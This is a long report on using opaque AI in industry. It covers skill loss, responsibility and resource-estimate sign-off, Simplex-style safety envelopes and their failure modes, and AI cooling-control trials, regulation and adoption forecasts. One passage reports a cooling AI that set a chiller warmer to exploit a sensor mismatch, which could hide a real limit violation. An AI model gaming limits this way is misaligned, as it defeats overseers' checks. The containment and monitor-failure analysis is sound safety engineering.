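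Newcomers may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than those who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Junior geologists who learn to interpret sections by correcting a model's interpretations could face the same problem, though interpreting rock is very different from school mathematics. The large meta-analyses do not resolve this question because, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, their estimates do not establish how collaboration with AI affects learning or the retention of skills.

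Companies can preserve skill by having people do some of the work unaided. If manual operation is safe, a plant like the one in Yokkaichi could run the column by hand for one shift in 30 and lose about 3% of the controller's steam savings. Diagnosing simulated faults would probably be more useful than routine manual running, given what the pilots forgot. An exploration company could have its geologists interpret some prospects before they open the model's map. A loss of skill would be much harder to detect there than in a hospital, because the company gets only a few drilling results a year.

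### Who answers for a mistake

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires some ability to predict its behaviour. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot always predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame any of them for harm it causes. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

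The main objection is that a company does not have to predict a particular action to be answerable for it. It chose the controller, the tests, the limits and the number of operators on each shift. It could also have known that a one-year trial cannot rule out a rare accident. A company that stores a chemical it does not fully understand is answerable for a leak on the same grounds. Similarly, Geoscientists Canada's *Insights into the Usage of AI Tools for Professional Geoscientists* (2025) states that geoscientists cannot delegate responsibility for a wrong answer or reduce it by blaming a faulty tool.

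Matthias's defenders can correctly reply that being answerable is different from being at fault. A court can make a company compensate its neighbours without showing that anyone acted badly. If the company took every reasonable precaution and the controller still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame. But this leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than Matthias described, because in most industrial cases somebody will have decided that the evidence was good enough, and others can judge whether that decision was reasonable.

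Companies are more likely to blame the wrong person than to find nobody to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible if they can influence a system, know enough about the situation and control their own actions, and that effective oversight requires both this responsibility and the right intentions. By the same argument, an operator who has five seconds to approve an action, and no readings except the controller's own, cannot oversee it effectively and should not take the blame when it goes wrong. The responsibility lies mainly with the managers who designed the job.

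### Signing for a mineral estimate

Mining already requires a named professional to answer for a listed company's published estimate of how much metal a deposit holds. The JORC Code calls this professional a Competent Person, who must belong to a recognised professional body and have at least five years' relevant experience with that type of deposit. JORC's *Competent Persons* explains that the public report must fairly reflect documentation this person prepared, and that the company needs their prior written consent to the form and context in which it appears.

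Canada's equivalent rule, National Instrument 43-101 (NI 43-101), uses the term "qualified person". Regulators introduced the rule in 2001 after a supposed gold discovery turned out to be a fraud (SRK, *Proposed Improvements to NI 43-101*, 2026). Qualified persons can disclaim responsibility for technical information only in limited circumstances, according to Cassels' *National Instrument 43-101 Use of Disclaimers in Technical Reports*. The company and its directors remain primarily responsible for what they publish.

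The signature means that a competent person did or supervised the work and considers the result reasonable, not that the metal is guaranteed to be there. Where a requirement depends on reasonableness, the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Companion Policy 43-101* (2025) tells qualified persons to ask what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, so a sincere belief is not enough. Under the proposed policy, they should also have enough experience to identify the assumptions, risks and problems that could make the data unreliable, and be able to defend their competence before their peers.

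People who sign for resource estimates already rely on software whose arithmetic they do not check line by line, and their judgments differ. Burnett (2025) reports a count of the methods used to classify resources by confidence, in which the most common combination of criteria accounted for only 6 of 45 cases and the method was unknown in 4. But a signer who uses a conventional method can say which samples determined the grade of a block and why, while one who uses a neural network they cannot follow needs some other reason to believe the grade before they can honestly sign for it.

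A second estimate can supply part of that reason. *Confidence at every stage*, by Cha of the software company Micromine, describes how geologists compared the company's neural network with kriging, a standard method that estimates each block from a weighted average of nearby samples. On an iron ore dataset, the two methods produced broadly similar grade distributions, though the network's estimate showed more local variation. Both methods used the same samples, so the similarity could reflect a shared error, although Cha calls the network's estimate entirely independent.

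The signer's job is harder when the estimates disagree. Suppose kriging gives 10 million tonnes at 1.0% copper and the network gives the same tonnage at 1.3%, a difference of 30,000 tonnes of metal. The signer has a reason to prefer the network if they can trace the difference to narrow, rich intervals that kriging smoothed away, or can show that the network predicts held-back drill holes in the same deposit more accurately than kriging does, at distances similar to those in the estimate. A signer who knows only that the network worked well at other mines should sign for the lower figure or for neither. Nimmo, in *ML and AI for Resource Estimation*, warns that a model built without careful analysis can be completely wrong without anyone realising it.

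To sign honestly, a professional therefore needs a defensible result but does not need to understand every parameter. Guidance from Geoscientists Canada supports this reading. It accepts that competent users may not have fully mastered the calculations, but requires them to understand how certain the results are and where they stop being valid. It recommends deriving the results, or a sample of them, by another method, and tells geoscientists not to use AI tools whose risks they cannot identify and manage. When geoscientists publish AI-generated results, they should name the professional responsible and disclose the methods, assumptions and limitations, including any lack of transparency or repeatability. The guidance is advisory and does not set a legal standard.

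In May 2026, JORC announced that the review of its reporting code was nearing completion. The redraft gives specialists a defined role, but the Competent Person is expected to have reviewed and understood the material they supply, according to Allens' *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code* (2025). A company could not meet that expectation by having a data scientist vouch for a network that the Competent Person had never examined. It is less clear how much of the network the Competent Person would have to understand.

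In Canada, comments on the proposed rule closed in October 2025, and BCSC (2025), the British Columbia regulator, scheduled the final version for 2026 or 2027. The draft's guidance on who may sign and their responsibilities does not mention AI, and it leaves the choice of method to the qualified person. The existing policy, in the version published by OSC (2024), Ontario's regulator, includes the expectation that a qualified person "will generally use" methods consistent with industry standard practice. The draft drops the word "generally", a small change that could affect the use of opaque models. Until a professional body accepts neural networks as standard practice, a signer may find it safer to use one as a check on a conventional estimate than as a replacement for it.

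The draft is stricter about untested ground. Under it, a company may publish the possible size and grade of an exploration target only if the figures rest on analytical results, and a target based on little or no real assessment is unsuitable for disclosure. A company could not meet this requirement with tonnes and grades based only on a promising area of a prospectivity map, regardless of who signed off on them.

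## Limits on what a model may do, and the rules that require them

Nobody can review every command from a controller that adjusts a plant every few seconds, the way a professional can review an estimate and refuse to sign it. Engineers can instead limit in advance how much harm a bad command could do. They define a safety envelope, a set of limits that the model's actions must stay within, and use separate equipment to enforce it. They then need less evidence about the model and more about the limits and the equipment.

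### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design for this is Simplex, which engineers developed in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, and a simpler baseline controller, which engineers have verified. A decision module, also verified, chooses between them. At each time step:

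1. The advanced controller, which may be an opaque model, proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state the plant would reach if it carried out the command.
3. It checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the plant within its limits from that state.
4. If so, the plant carries out the command. If not, the baseline controller takes over.

Step 3 checks whether the plant's state is recoverable, which is stricter than checking whether it is within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the plant safe from then on. The state of a car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h is admissible but not recoverable. Designers commonly add a margin to the recoverable region, based on how fast the state can change and how often the module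 checks it.

Suppose a vessel must stay below 10 bar. The pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar a second, and after the baseline controller takes over, it can rise another 1.5 bar before the cooling takes effect. The vessel is therefore recoverable only below 8.5 bar. If the module checks every five seconds, the pressure could rise by 1 bar between checks, so the module should switch to the baseline controller at 7.5 bar. With a check every second, it could wait until 8.3 bar. If the process is most efficient at 8 bar, checking every five seconds would keep the plant from running at that pressure, and the plant would lose some of the savings it bought the model for.

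The baseline controller has to keep the plant safe, but it doesn't have to run it well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. No pilot could fly a mission that way, but engineers can verify one manoeuvre much more easily than a whole flight.

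### How containment shortens the test

The control model discussed earlier broke even at one accident in 10,000 days, and demonstrating that rate would take 82 years of accident-free operation. Suppose the model runs inside a Simplex arrangement and proposes a dangerous command once in 100 days, and the arrangement fails to contain one in 1,000 of these commands. An accident then happens about once in 100,000 days.

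Engineers can estimate both numbers in a reasonable time. The decision module records every takeover, so a year of operation shows roughly how often the model proposes something dangerous. If the arrangement handled 3,000 dangerous commands in a realistic simulation without a failure, engineers could conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000 times. A rise in takeovers would also warn the operators that the model had drifted, before anyone was hurt.

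The calculation assumes that the model's errors and the arrangement's failures are independent. If 5% of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the decision module, the accident rate rises to about one in 2,000 days, five times the break-even rate.

### Where the arrangement can fail

A faulty sensor can make the arrangement fail even when everything else works. If the pressure gauge in the example reads 0.5 bar low, the vessel may be at 8 bar when the module receives a reading of 7.5. The pressure could then reach 9 bar before the next check and 10.5 before the cooling takes effect. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for an error of this size, or give the decision module its own gauge.

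Slow checks or a wrong assumption about the plant can delay the switch to the baseline controller. If a runaway reaction raises the pressure by 0.4 bar a second instead of the assumed 0.2, the vessel could go from 7.5 to 9.5 bar between checks, and the baseline controller would take over too late. The limits may also be wrong, for instance if corrosion has weakened a vessel that engineers rated for 10 bar when it was new.

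The baseline controller and the decision module also have to run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a plant only from faults in the advanced controller. If all three programs run on one computer and it freezes, the plant has no protection. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore treats a monitor as trustworthy only if it is suitably isolated from the system it monitors.

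Some plants have no baseline controller that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces this verification with checks during operation. Such a system can keep the last backup plan it found safe and switch to it if a new command fails the check. In one case study, simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the check correctly predicting how the aircraft will move.

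Hazards that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Suppose the envelope limits pressure and temperature, and the model learns to save energy by running a pipe at low flow. Deposits build up, but no reading crosses a limit until the pipe blocks. A conventional controller might never have run the pipe that way for long, but a model that searches for savings is likely to find conditions its designers did not consider. Studying what the model does, and why, is therefore still useful inside an envelope, because it can reveal hazards that should be added to the list.

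### AI control of cooling

Google's data centres were an early large-scale case of AI control. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings, which staff could accept or reject. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% of cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the claim was not peer reviewed or reproducible.

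The developers moved to direct control because operators told them that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). In the new system, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose settings that met limits the operators had defined. The local control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time.

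Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30%, up from 12% when autonomous control began. They had restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The figures are the company's own and compare the system with its past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain some of the difference.

### A controlled test in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much better evidence. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions by their measured results. The researchers worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to test a version of the Google system on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers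 discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. With the AI in control, cooling used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

Every five minutes, the program went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of each temperature setting.
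2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limits on sensor readings.
3. The program discarded a combination if the average predicted reading plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeded a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising combination that it was less certain about.

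If the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks' average prediction is 44.4°F, the program keeps the combination when their standard deviation is 0.4°F, because the sum of the average and the standard deviation is 44.8°F. It discards the combination when the standard deviation is 0.8°F, because the sum is then 45.2°F.

The program could guarantee that its own settings stayed within their limits, but not that sensor readings would, because it relied on the networks' predictions for those. An error shared by all ten networks would pass the check in step 3. The building's own control system therefore checked each command separately and took back control if the AI exceeded a limit by too much or produced no command. An operator then had to switch the AI back on.

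The backup used ordinary rules based on experience and physics, rather than the formally verified controller of a strict Simplex arrangement. That was probably adequate for buildings, where a brief failure usually causes only discomfort. A chemical plant would need stronger evidence that its backup could recover the plant from any state the AI might put it in.

### What the limits missed

Writing the limits was difficult. Facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues found these problems partly by looking for actions that the conventional controller took but the AI was forbidden to take. This method finds limits that are too strict,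 but it would not find a missing limit, which only becomes apparent when the AI does something nobody wanted.

The AI also learned to work around a mismatch between sensors. The sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied, so the AI set that chiller to 47°F to get a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful adjustment, and it was if the main sensor was correct. But if the main sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was at 47°F, above the limit, and the system would not have recorded a violation.

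The usual accuracy tests did not reveal another problem. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so early networks predicted energy use well from the weather and demand without using the settings. Such a network is useless for choosing settings. The developers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected, such as higher energy use from running too many chillers at low demand. They eventually checked a few dozen such relationships, and the results became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They sometimes accepted a larger average prediction error to get a model that correctly predicted the effects of changing settings. The developers could do this without following the networks' internal calculations, but they needed engineers who understood the plant.

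The savings might also differ over a full year. The AI saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment has little spare capacity, and the tests ran mostly in the milder months between summer and winter. But Trane had tuned its own controller before the trial, so an average building might save more.

### AI cooling since 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two-building trial as a pair of field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the system may have been a predictive controller. The distinction matters little for safety, since either kind of system needs limits and a fallback, but the uncertainty shows how little outsiders know about one of the most cited examples of industrial AI.

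Google reports in *Driving sustainable innovation for society* that in 2025 its data centres used 0.09 units of energy on overheads such as cooling for every unit used by the computers, against an industry average of 0.54. This figure reflects the whole design of the buildings, so it does not measure what AI control contributed. If all the overhead were cooling and AI had cut it by 30%, the data centres' total energy use would have fallen by only about 3%.

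Newer results come from other operators. Zhan (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre over about 2,000 hours of tests, with no violations of its limits. By the rule of three, a test of that length rules out only rates above about one violation every 28 days. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that AI controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed, and that simulations with simplified assumptions can overstate savings. It also describes a method that first trained a controller to imitate existing practice and then corrected its unsafe commands before they took effect. This method prevented far more overheating than penalising unsafe commands during training did, a result that supports enforcing limits from outside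 the model.

In March 2026, the vendor Phaidra (2026) announced that it was extending AI control across the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which delays them by three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller monitors the computers' power use instead and, according to the company, responds in under ten seconds and reduces temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%.

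Phaidra says operators can then safely run the cooling water warmer to save energy. But if the AI fails and a conventional controller takes over, the response is slow again, and warmer water leaves less time before the computers overheat. The safe water temperature therefore depends on how fast the backup responds, however good the AI is. The computers can slow down to avoid damage, so the loss would mostly be computing time. In a chemical plant, using up the safety margin this way could cause an accident.

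An operator can introduce such a system gradually. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, describes starting in simulation, then testing on real control hardware, then running in shadow operation, and finally giving the AI control in phases. The developers build the safety limits during simulation, before connecting the controller to any real equipment.

### Releasing money in stages

An exploration company can limit the loss from a bad drilling decision by releasing money in stages, though it has no baseline controller to take over. In the earlier drilling example, each hole costs $1 million and a discovery is worth $50 million. The success rate is 3% if the model's record carries over to the new district and 1% if it does not. If the company sees a 40% chance that the record carries over, each hole loses $0.1 million on average, and committing to 40 holes has an expected loss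 of $4 million.

The company could instead commit to only five holes and drill the other 35 if the results support the model. The first five holes have an expected loss of $0.5 million. If they reliably show whether the record carries over, the company has a 40% chance of continuing, with an expected gain of $17.5 million from the remaining holes, and otherwise it stops. The whole plan has an expected gain of $6.5 million. Staging the drilling makes the project worth starting, even though the company understands the model no better than before.

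The company cannot judge this by whether five holes hit ore, because all five would probably miss even if the model were good. It has to test something that each hole reveals, such as whether the predicted rock type and alteration are present at the predicted depth. If this test is right 80% of the time, the expected gain falls to $3 million. If it is no better than a coin toss, the plan loses $2.25 million on average. The company should therefore apply Caers's advice on hypotheses to its payments and decide before drilling which results would justify the next payment.

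A company that releases $5 million for drilling cannot lose more than that on the holes, however wrong the model is. A spending limit is more dependable in this respect than a safety envelope, which protects only against the hazards on its list. But the company can still miss deposits in ground the model has rejected. The limit also works only if the company waits for results before spending more, and waiting delays the project, which is why KoBold broke ground early at Mingomba.

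### Guidance for operational technology

CISA, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and their partners recommend many of these precautions in their December 2025 guidance on operational technology. Their clearest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. The agencies accept that language models can help with other tasks, such as scheduling maintenance.

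For other kinds of AI, the agencies focus on containment. They advise operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop
- set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to a system without AI
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- plan for the new kinds of failure that the AI introduces, including how to bypass or replace it

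They also want operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Operators should test the AI sufficiently on separate equipment before testing it in the live plant. In vendor contracts, they should keep the power to disable AI features and ask the vendor to tell them if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice.

The agencies encourage operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, because opaque systems are hard to audit. But they call it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for operational technology. Under this guidance, an operator could therefore use an opaque model with a sound fallback, but should not rely on an explanation tool in place of the fallback.

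The advice on human involvement is harder to apply to fast controllers, as Google's operators found when they had to carry out each cooling recommendation themselves. The agencies suggest giving people a chance to intervene when a reading crosses a threshold or conflicts with another sensor's. This is more realistic than requiring approval every five minutes, but the plant still needs an automatic response to problems that develop faster than a person can act.

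The guidance is voluntary. It refers operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, which has been working on a profile of the framework for critical infrastructure.

### Functional-safety standards

CISA and its partners observe that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. Those standards, such as IEC 61508, cover functional safety, which depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. Engineers traditionally demonstrate functional safety by specifying exactly what the software must do and verifying that it does so. This method does not suit neural networks well, because they learn their behaviour from data.

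ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the gap. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. In the first case, a neural network might decide when to shut down a reactor. Developers would need strong evidence about the network itself, and for many networks no accepted method can provide it. In the second case, the network only optimises the reactor, and a conventional system shuts it down if the pressure gets too high. Most of the safety evidence then has to cover the conventional system, as in Simplex.

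The report discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect safety, but it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC designed its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding and applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act as adopted defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Examples in its recitals include water-pressure monitoring systems and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

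AI that chooses drill targets is not on this list, and neither is a controller for an ordinary chemical plant. The controller could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of machinery or pressure equipment that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. If an independent safety system would make an AI failure harmless, the operator has a better case that the AI is not a safety component, though regulators and courts may take a stricter view.

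Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require anyone to be able to follow the model's calculations, so a well-documented neural network could comply.

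Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. A stop button meets the last requirement only if stopping is safe, and in many plants that depends on having a controller that can take over. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

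Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure. If an AI system cuts off residents' heating, they therefore cannot use that article to find out why.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, operators in the EU have to rely mainly on existing safety law and voluntary guidance when they use AI in these roles.

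| Document | Explanation | Containment | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance (voluntary) | Encouraged where possible | Fallback to conventional or manual control | Off the live plant first, then continuously |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (informative) | Discussed as one property among several | Conventional safety functions around the AI | Discussed, with no pass mark |
| EU AI Act (binding, high-risk duties postponed) | Enough information to interpret and use the output | Ability to override and stop safely | Required before the system goes on the market |

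None of these documents bans opaque models from industrial plants. The Act comes closest to requiring explanations, but a provider could meet Article 13 with good documentation and still be unable to say why its model issued a particular command. An operator who needs such explanations, for example to investigate an accident, should make them a condition of the purchase.

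## Adoption forecasts and dependence across an industry

An operator that believes it must buy a system before its competitors do is in a weak position to negotiate such conditions. Forecasts of rapid adoption encourage this belief. Some come from people who benefit if others believe them, and "use" in these forecasts can mean anything from drafting an email to running a furnace.

### Forecasts for exploration

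KoBold's aim of raising the discovery rate twentyfold has no deadline, so nobody can say the company has missed it. Mining For Zambia cited the figure in a question to Goldman in 2023, and he explained KoBold's approach without disputing the number. KoBold depends on investors, who are more likely to fund it if they think the aim is realistic.

Outsiders could still test KoBold's aim. About 0.29% of exploration projects led to a discovery, according to the 2023 industry figures given earlier. KoBold counts discoveries per dollar, but if its projects cost about as much as other companies', twenty times the industry rate would be 5.8%, or one project in 17. A company with that rate has a 70% chance of at least one discovery in 20 projects, compared with 6% for an ordinary explorer. Even one new discovery from a complete list of 20 projects, excluding Mingomba, would therefore be good evidence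 for the higher rate.

Caers predicted in 2025 that AI would not make discoveries by putting "a big red cross on a map" for robots to drill. Goldman had likewise denied that KoBold's method produces a treasure map. So far the prediction has held. Earth AI's geologists still visit the zones its model marks. MetalCore, a platform the company NRED is developing, returns a score from 0 to 100 for any location in about two minutes, but Canadian Mining Journal's *AI goes prospecting* explains that the score does not predict a deposit underground. Caers has an interest in this forecast too, because an industrial affiliates programme paid for his essay and his research programme has produced several start-ups that apply AI to exploration.

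Caers also expects explorers to make more discoveries near known deposits than in unexplored areas over the next decade or so. If he is right, companies will mostly use models close to the areas that supplied their training data, where a model with a good record is most likely to keep performing well.

Neither KoBold nor Caers forecasts how many companies will use AI, or by when. Dated adoption forecasts for mining, oil and gas, or power are hard to find. Caers can hardly imagine oil and gas reservoir engineering without AI, but calls its current use in mineral exploration, mining and processing "sporadic and anecdotal". Steven Zhang of the Geological Survey of Canada told Canadian Mining Journal that substantial evidence has been published on machine learning in exploration up to the prototype stage, but far less on systems in use.

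### Forecasts that came due

The US Census Bureau collects better forecasts by asking businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. Respondents have little to gain from exaggerating. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the firms' answers implied 22% within six months. Actual use was close to that forecast in late July, at 21.8%, and rose to 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

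Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that such expectations had also predicted earlier adoption well. In November 2025, manufacturers expected their rate of AI use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points in six months. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that about 12% of them used AI at the time of the Bureau's special survey that winter, so their forecast implied 17% or 18% by mid-2026. This forecast is less reliable than the national one because the standard errors for single sectors are 1 to 3 points. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted for the special survey replied.

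A pessimistic reading of the same survey was less accurate. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that employment-weighted use had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand surprisingly flimsy. Use then rose through most of 2026. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in early October.

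The wording of the survey question affects measured growth as much as the trend does. Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked businesses about AI "in producing goods or services", and 10% said yes in September. It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes in November. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to have grown by a factor of almost 2.5 in about a year. On the newer question alone, it grew by a factor of 1.4. In October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, but this seems to have changed the answers little.

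Factories have adopted physical technology much more slowly. Goldschlag notes that a factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and that 60 years later only 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots. Software spreads faster, but a controller that needs new sensors, safety tests and a fallback may spread at a pace closer to that of robots than that of chatbots.

### What companies use AI for

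Surveys of AI use in 2026 give very different totals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries. A European Central Bank study covered the euro area, according to Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026).

| Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US employer businesses outside farming, early October 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
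| Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| About 6,000 euro-area firms, 2025 | Any level of use | About 70% |
| The same euro-area firms | Use that the firm calls significant | 7% |

The same firms gave both answers, so the gap between 70% and 7% comes entirely from the definition. None of these figures measures how often firms rely on a model to decide where to drill or how to run a reactor.

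Most business use of AI seems to be outside industrial operations. Among US firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing and 41% in information technology, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions least likely to use it. In the four-country survey, 41% of firms used AI to generate text but only 9% used it in robotics, according to TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?*. The most ambiguous figure is the 45% of US users that apply AI to strategy and business development, because it would include both an executive who asks a chatbot to summarise a market report and one who lets a model choose an investment.

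BHP, one of the largest mining companies, described three uses of AI at a conference in March 2026, according to Investing News Network's *BHP*. Its geologists used AI to extract data on thousands of drill holes from 30,000 old documents, which took hours instead of months. Cameras and machine learning detect oversized rocks on a conveyor and can stop the belt automatically. At the Escondida mine in Chile, a simulation helps staff plan blasting and blend ore for the mill. None of these uses commits the company to a new mine, and only the conveyor system acts without approval. Stopping the belt by mistake reduces production but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

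### The argument from competition

ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security managers, names competition as one reason AI is spreading in industrial operations. It argues that companies using AI to reduce downtime and extend equipment life gain a cost advantage, and that boards ask why their own company is not moving faster. As a reason to adopt AI, this argument depends on AI giving its users an advantage and on companies without that advantage losing out to those that have it.

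These premises can explain why even a doubtful company buys AI, but they don't show that it should rely on it, because the first premise assumes that the AI works well enough to help. The survey evidence for that assumption is weak. The euro-area study found no significant difference in productivity between users and non-users overall, and nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, which nobody can check until 2029. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms with broader AI use perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

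Even a real cost advantage can mislead competitors. The opaque controller in an earlier example saves a plant $2 million a year but raises its annual chance of a $1 billion accident to 1 in 1,000. If ten companies install it, there is a 95% chance that none of them has an accident in five years. Because the market penalises the added risk only after an accident, their rivals will probably see ten plants with lower costs and clean records, and copy them.

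Exploration companies face a different pressure, because a rival may claim promising ground first. This is a reason to decide quickly, but drilling a hole in barren rock still costs $1 million. Caers sees the fear of missing out everywhere and thinks mining companies don't need it. Companies under competitive pressure can also still choose what to delegate. One that has fallen behind in searching old reports can buy software for that and let its geologists choose where to drill.

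### Ten explorers and one model

Competition can also push companies towards the same model. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for an industry in which all decisions of one kind come from a single algorithm. The usual worry is that one unexpected change will make every user fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even without such a change.

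In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses last gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it might get the evaluator's first choice, which would reflect different errors. Under the conditions of the proof, the last firm hires a better candidate on average by using its own evaluator when the evaluator and the algorithm are equally accurate.

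Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms will prefer whatever the other does, even though the firms would make better hires in total if both used people. When both use the algorithm, its extra accuracy doesn't make up for the lost independence between their decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

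Something similar can happen in exploration. Suppose ten companies search a district that contains one deposit. Each picks one site, and those that pick the right site share the deposit equally. Each company's own method has an independent 20% chance of being right, while a shared model sends all its users to the same site.

| | All use their own methods | All use a model that is right 30% of the time | All use a model that is right 75% of the time |
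|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone finds the deposit | 89% | 30% | 75% |
| Each company's average share of the deposit | 8.9% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Average share for one company that goes back to its own method | – | 14.6% | 6.5% |

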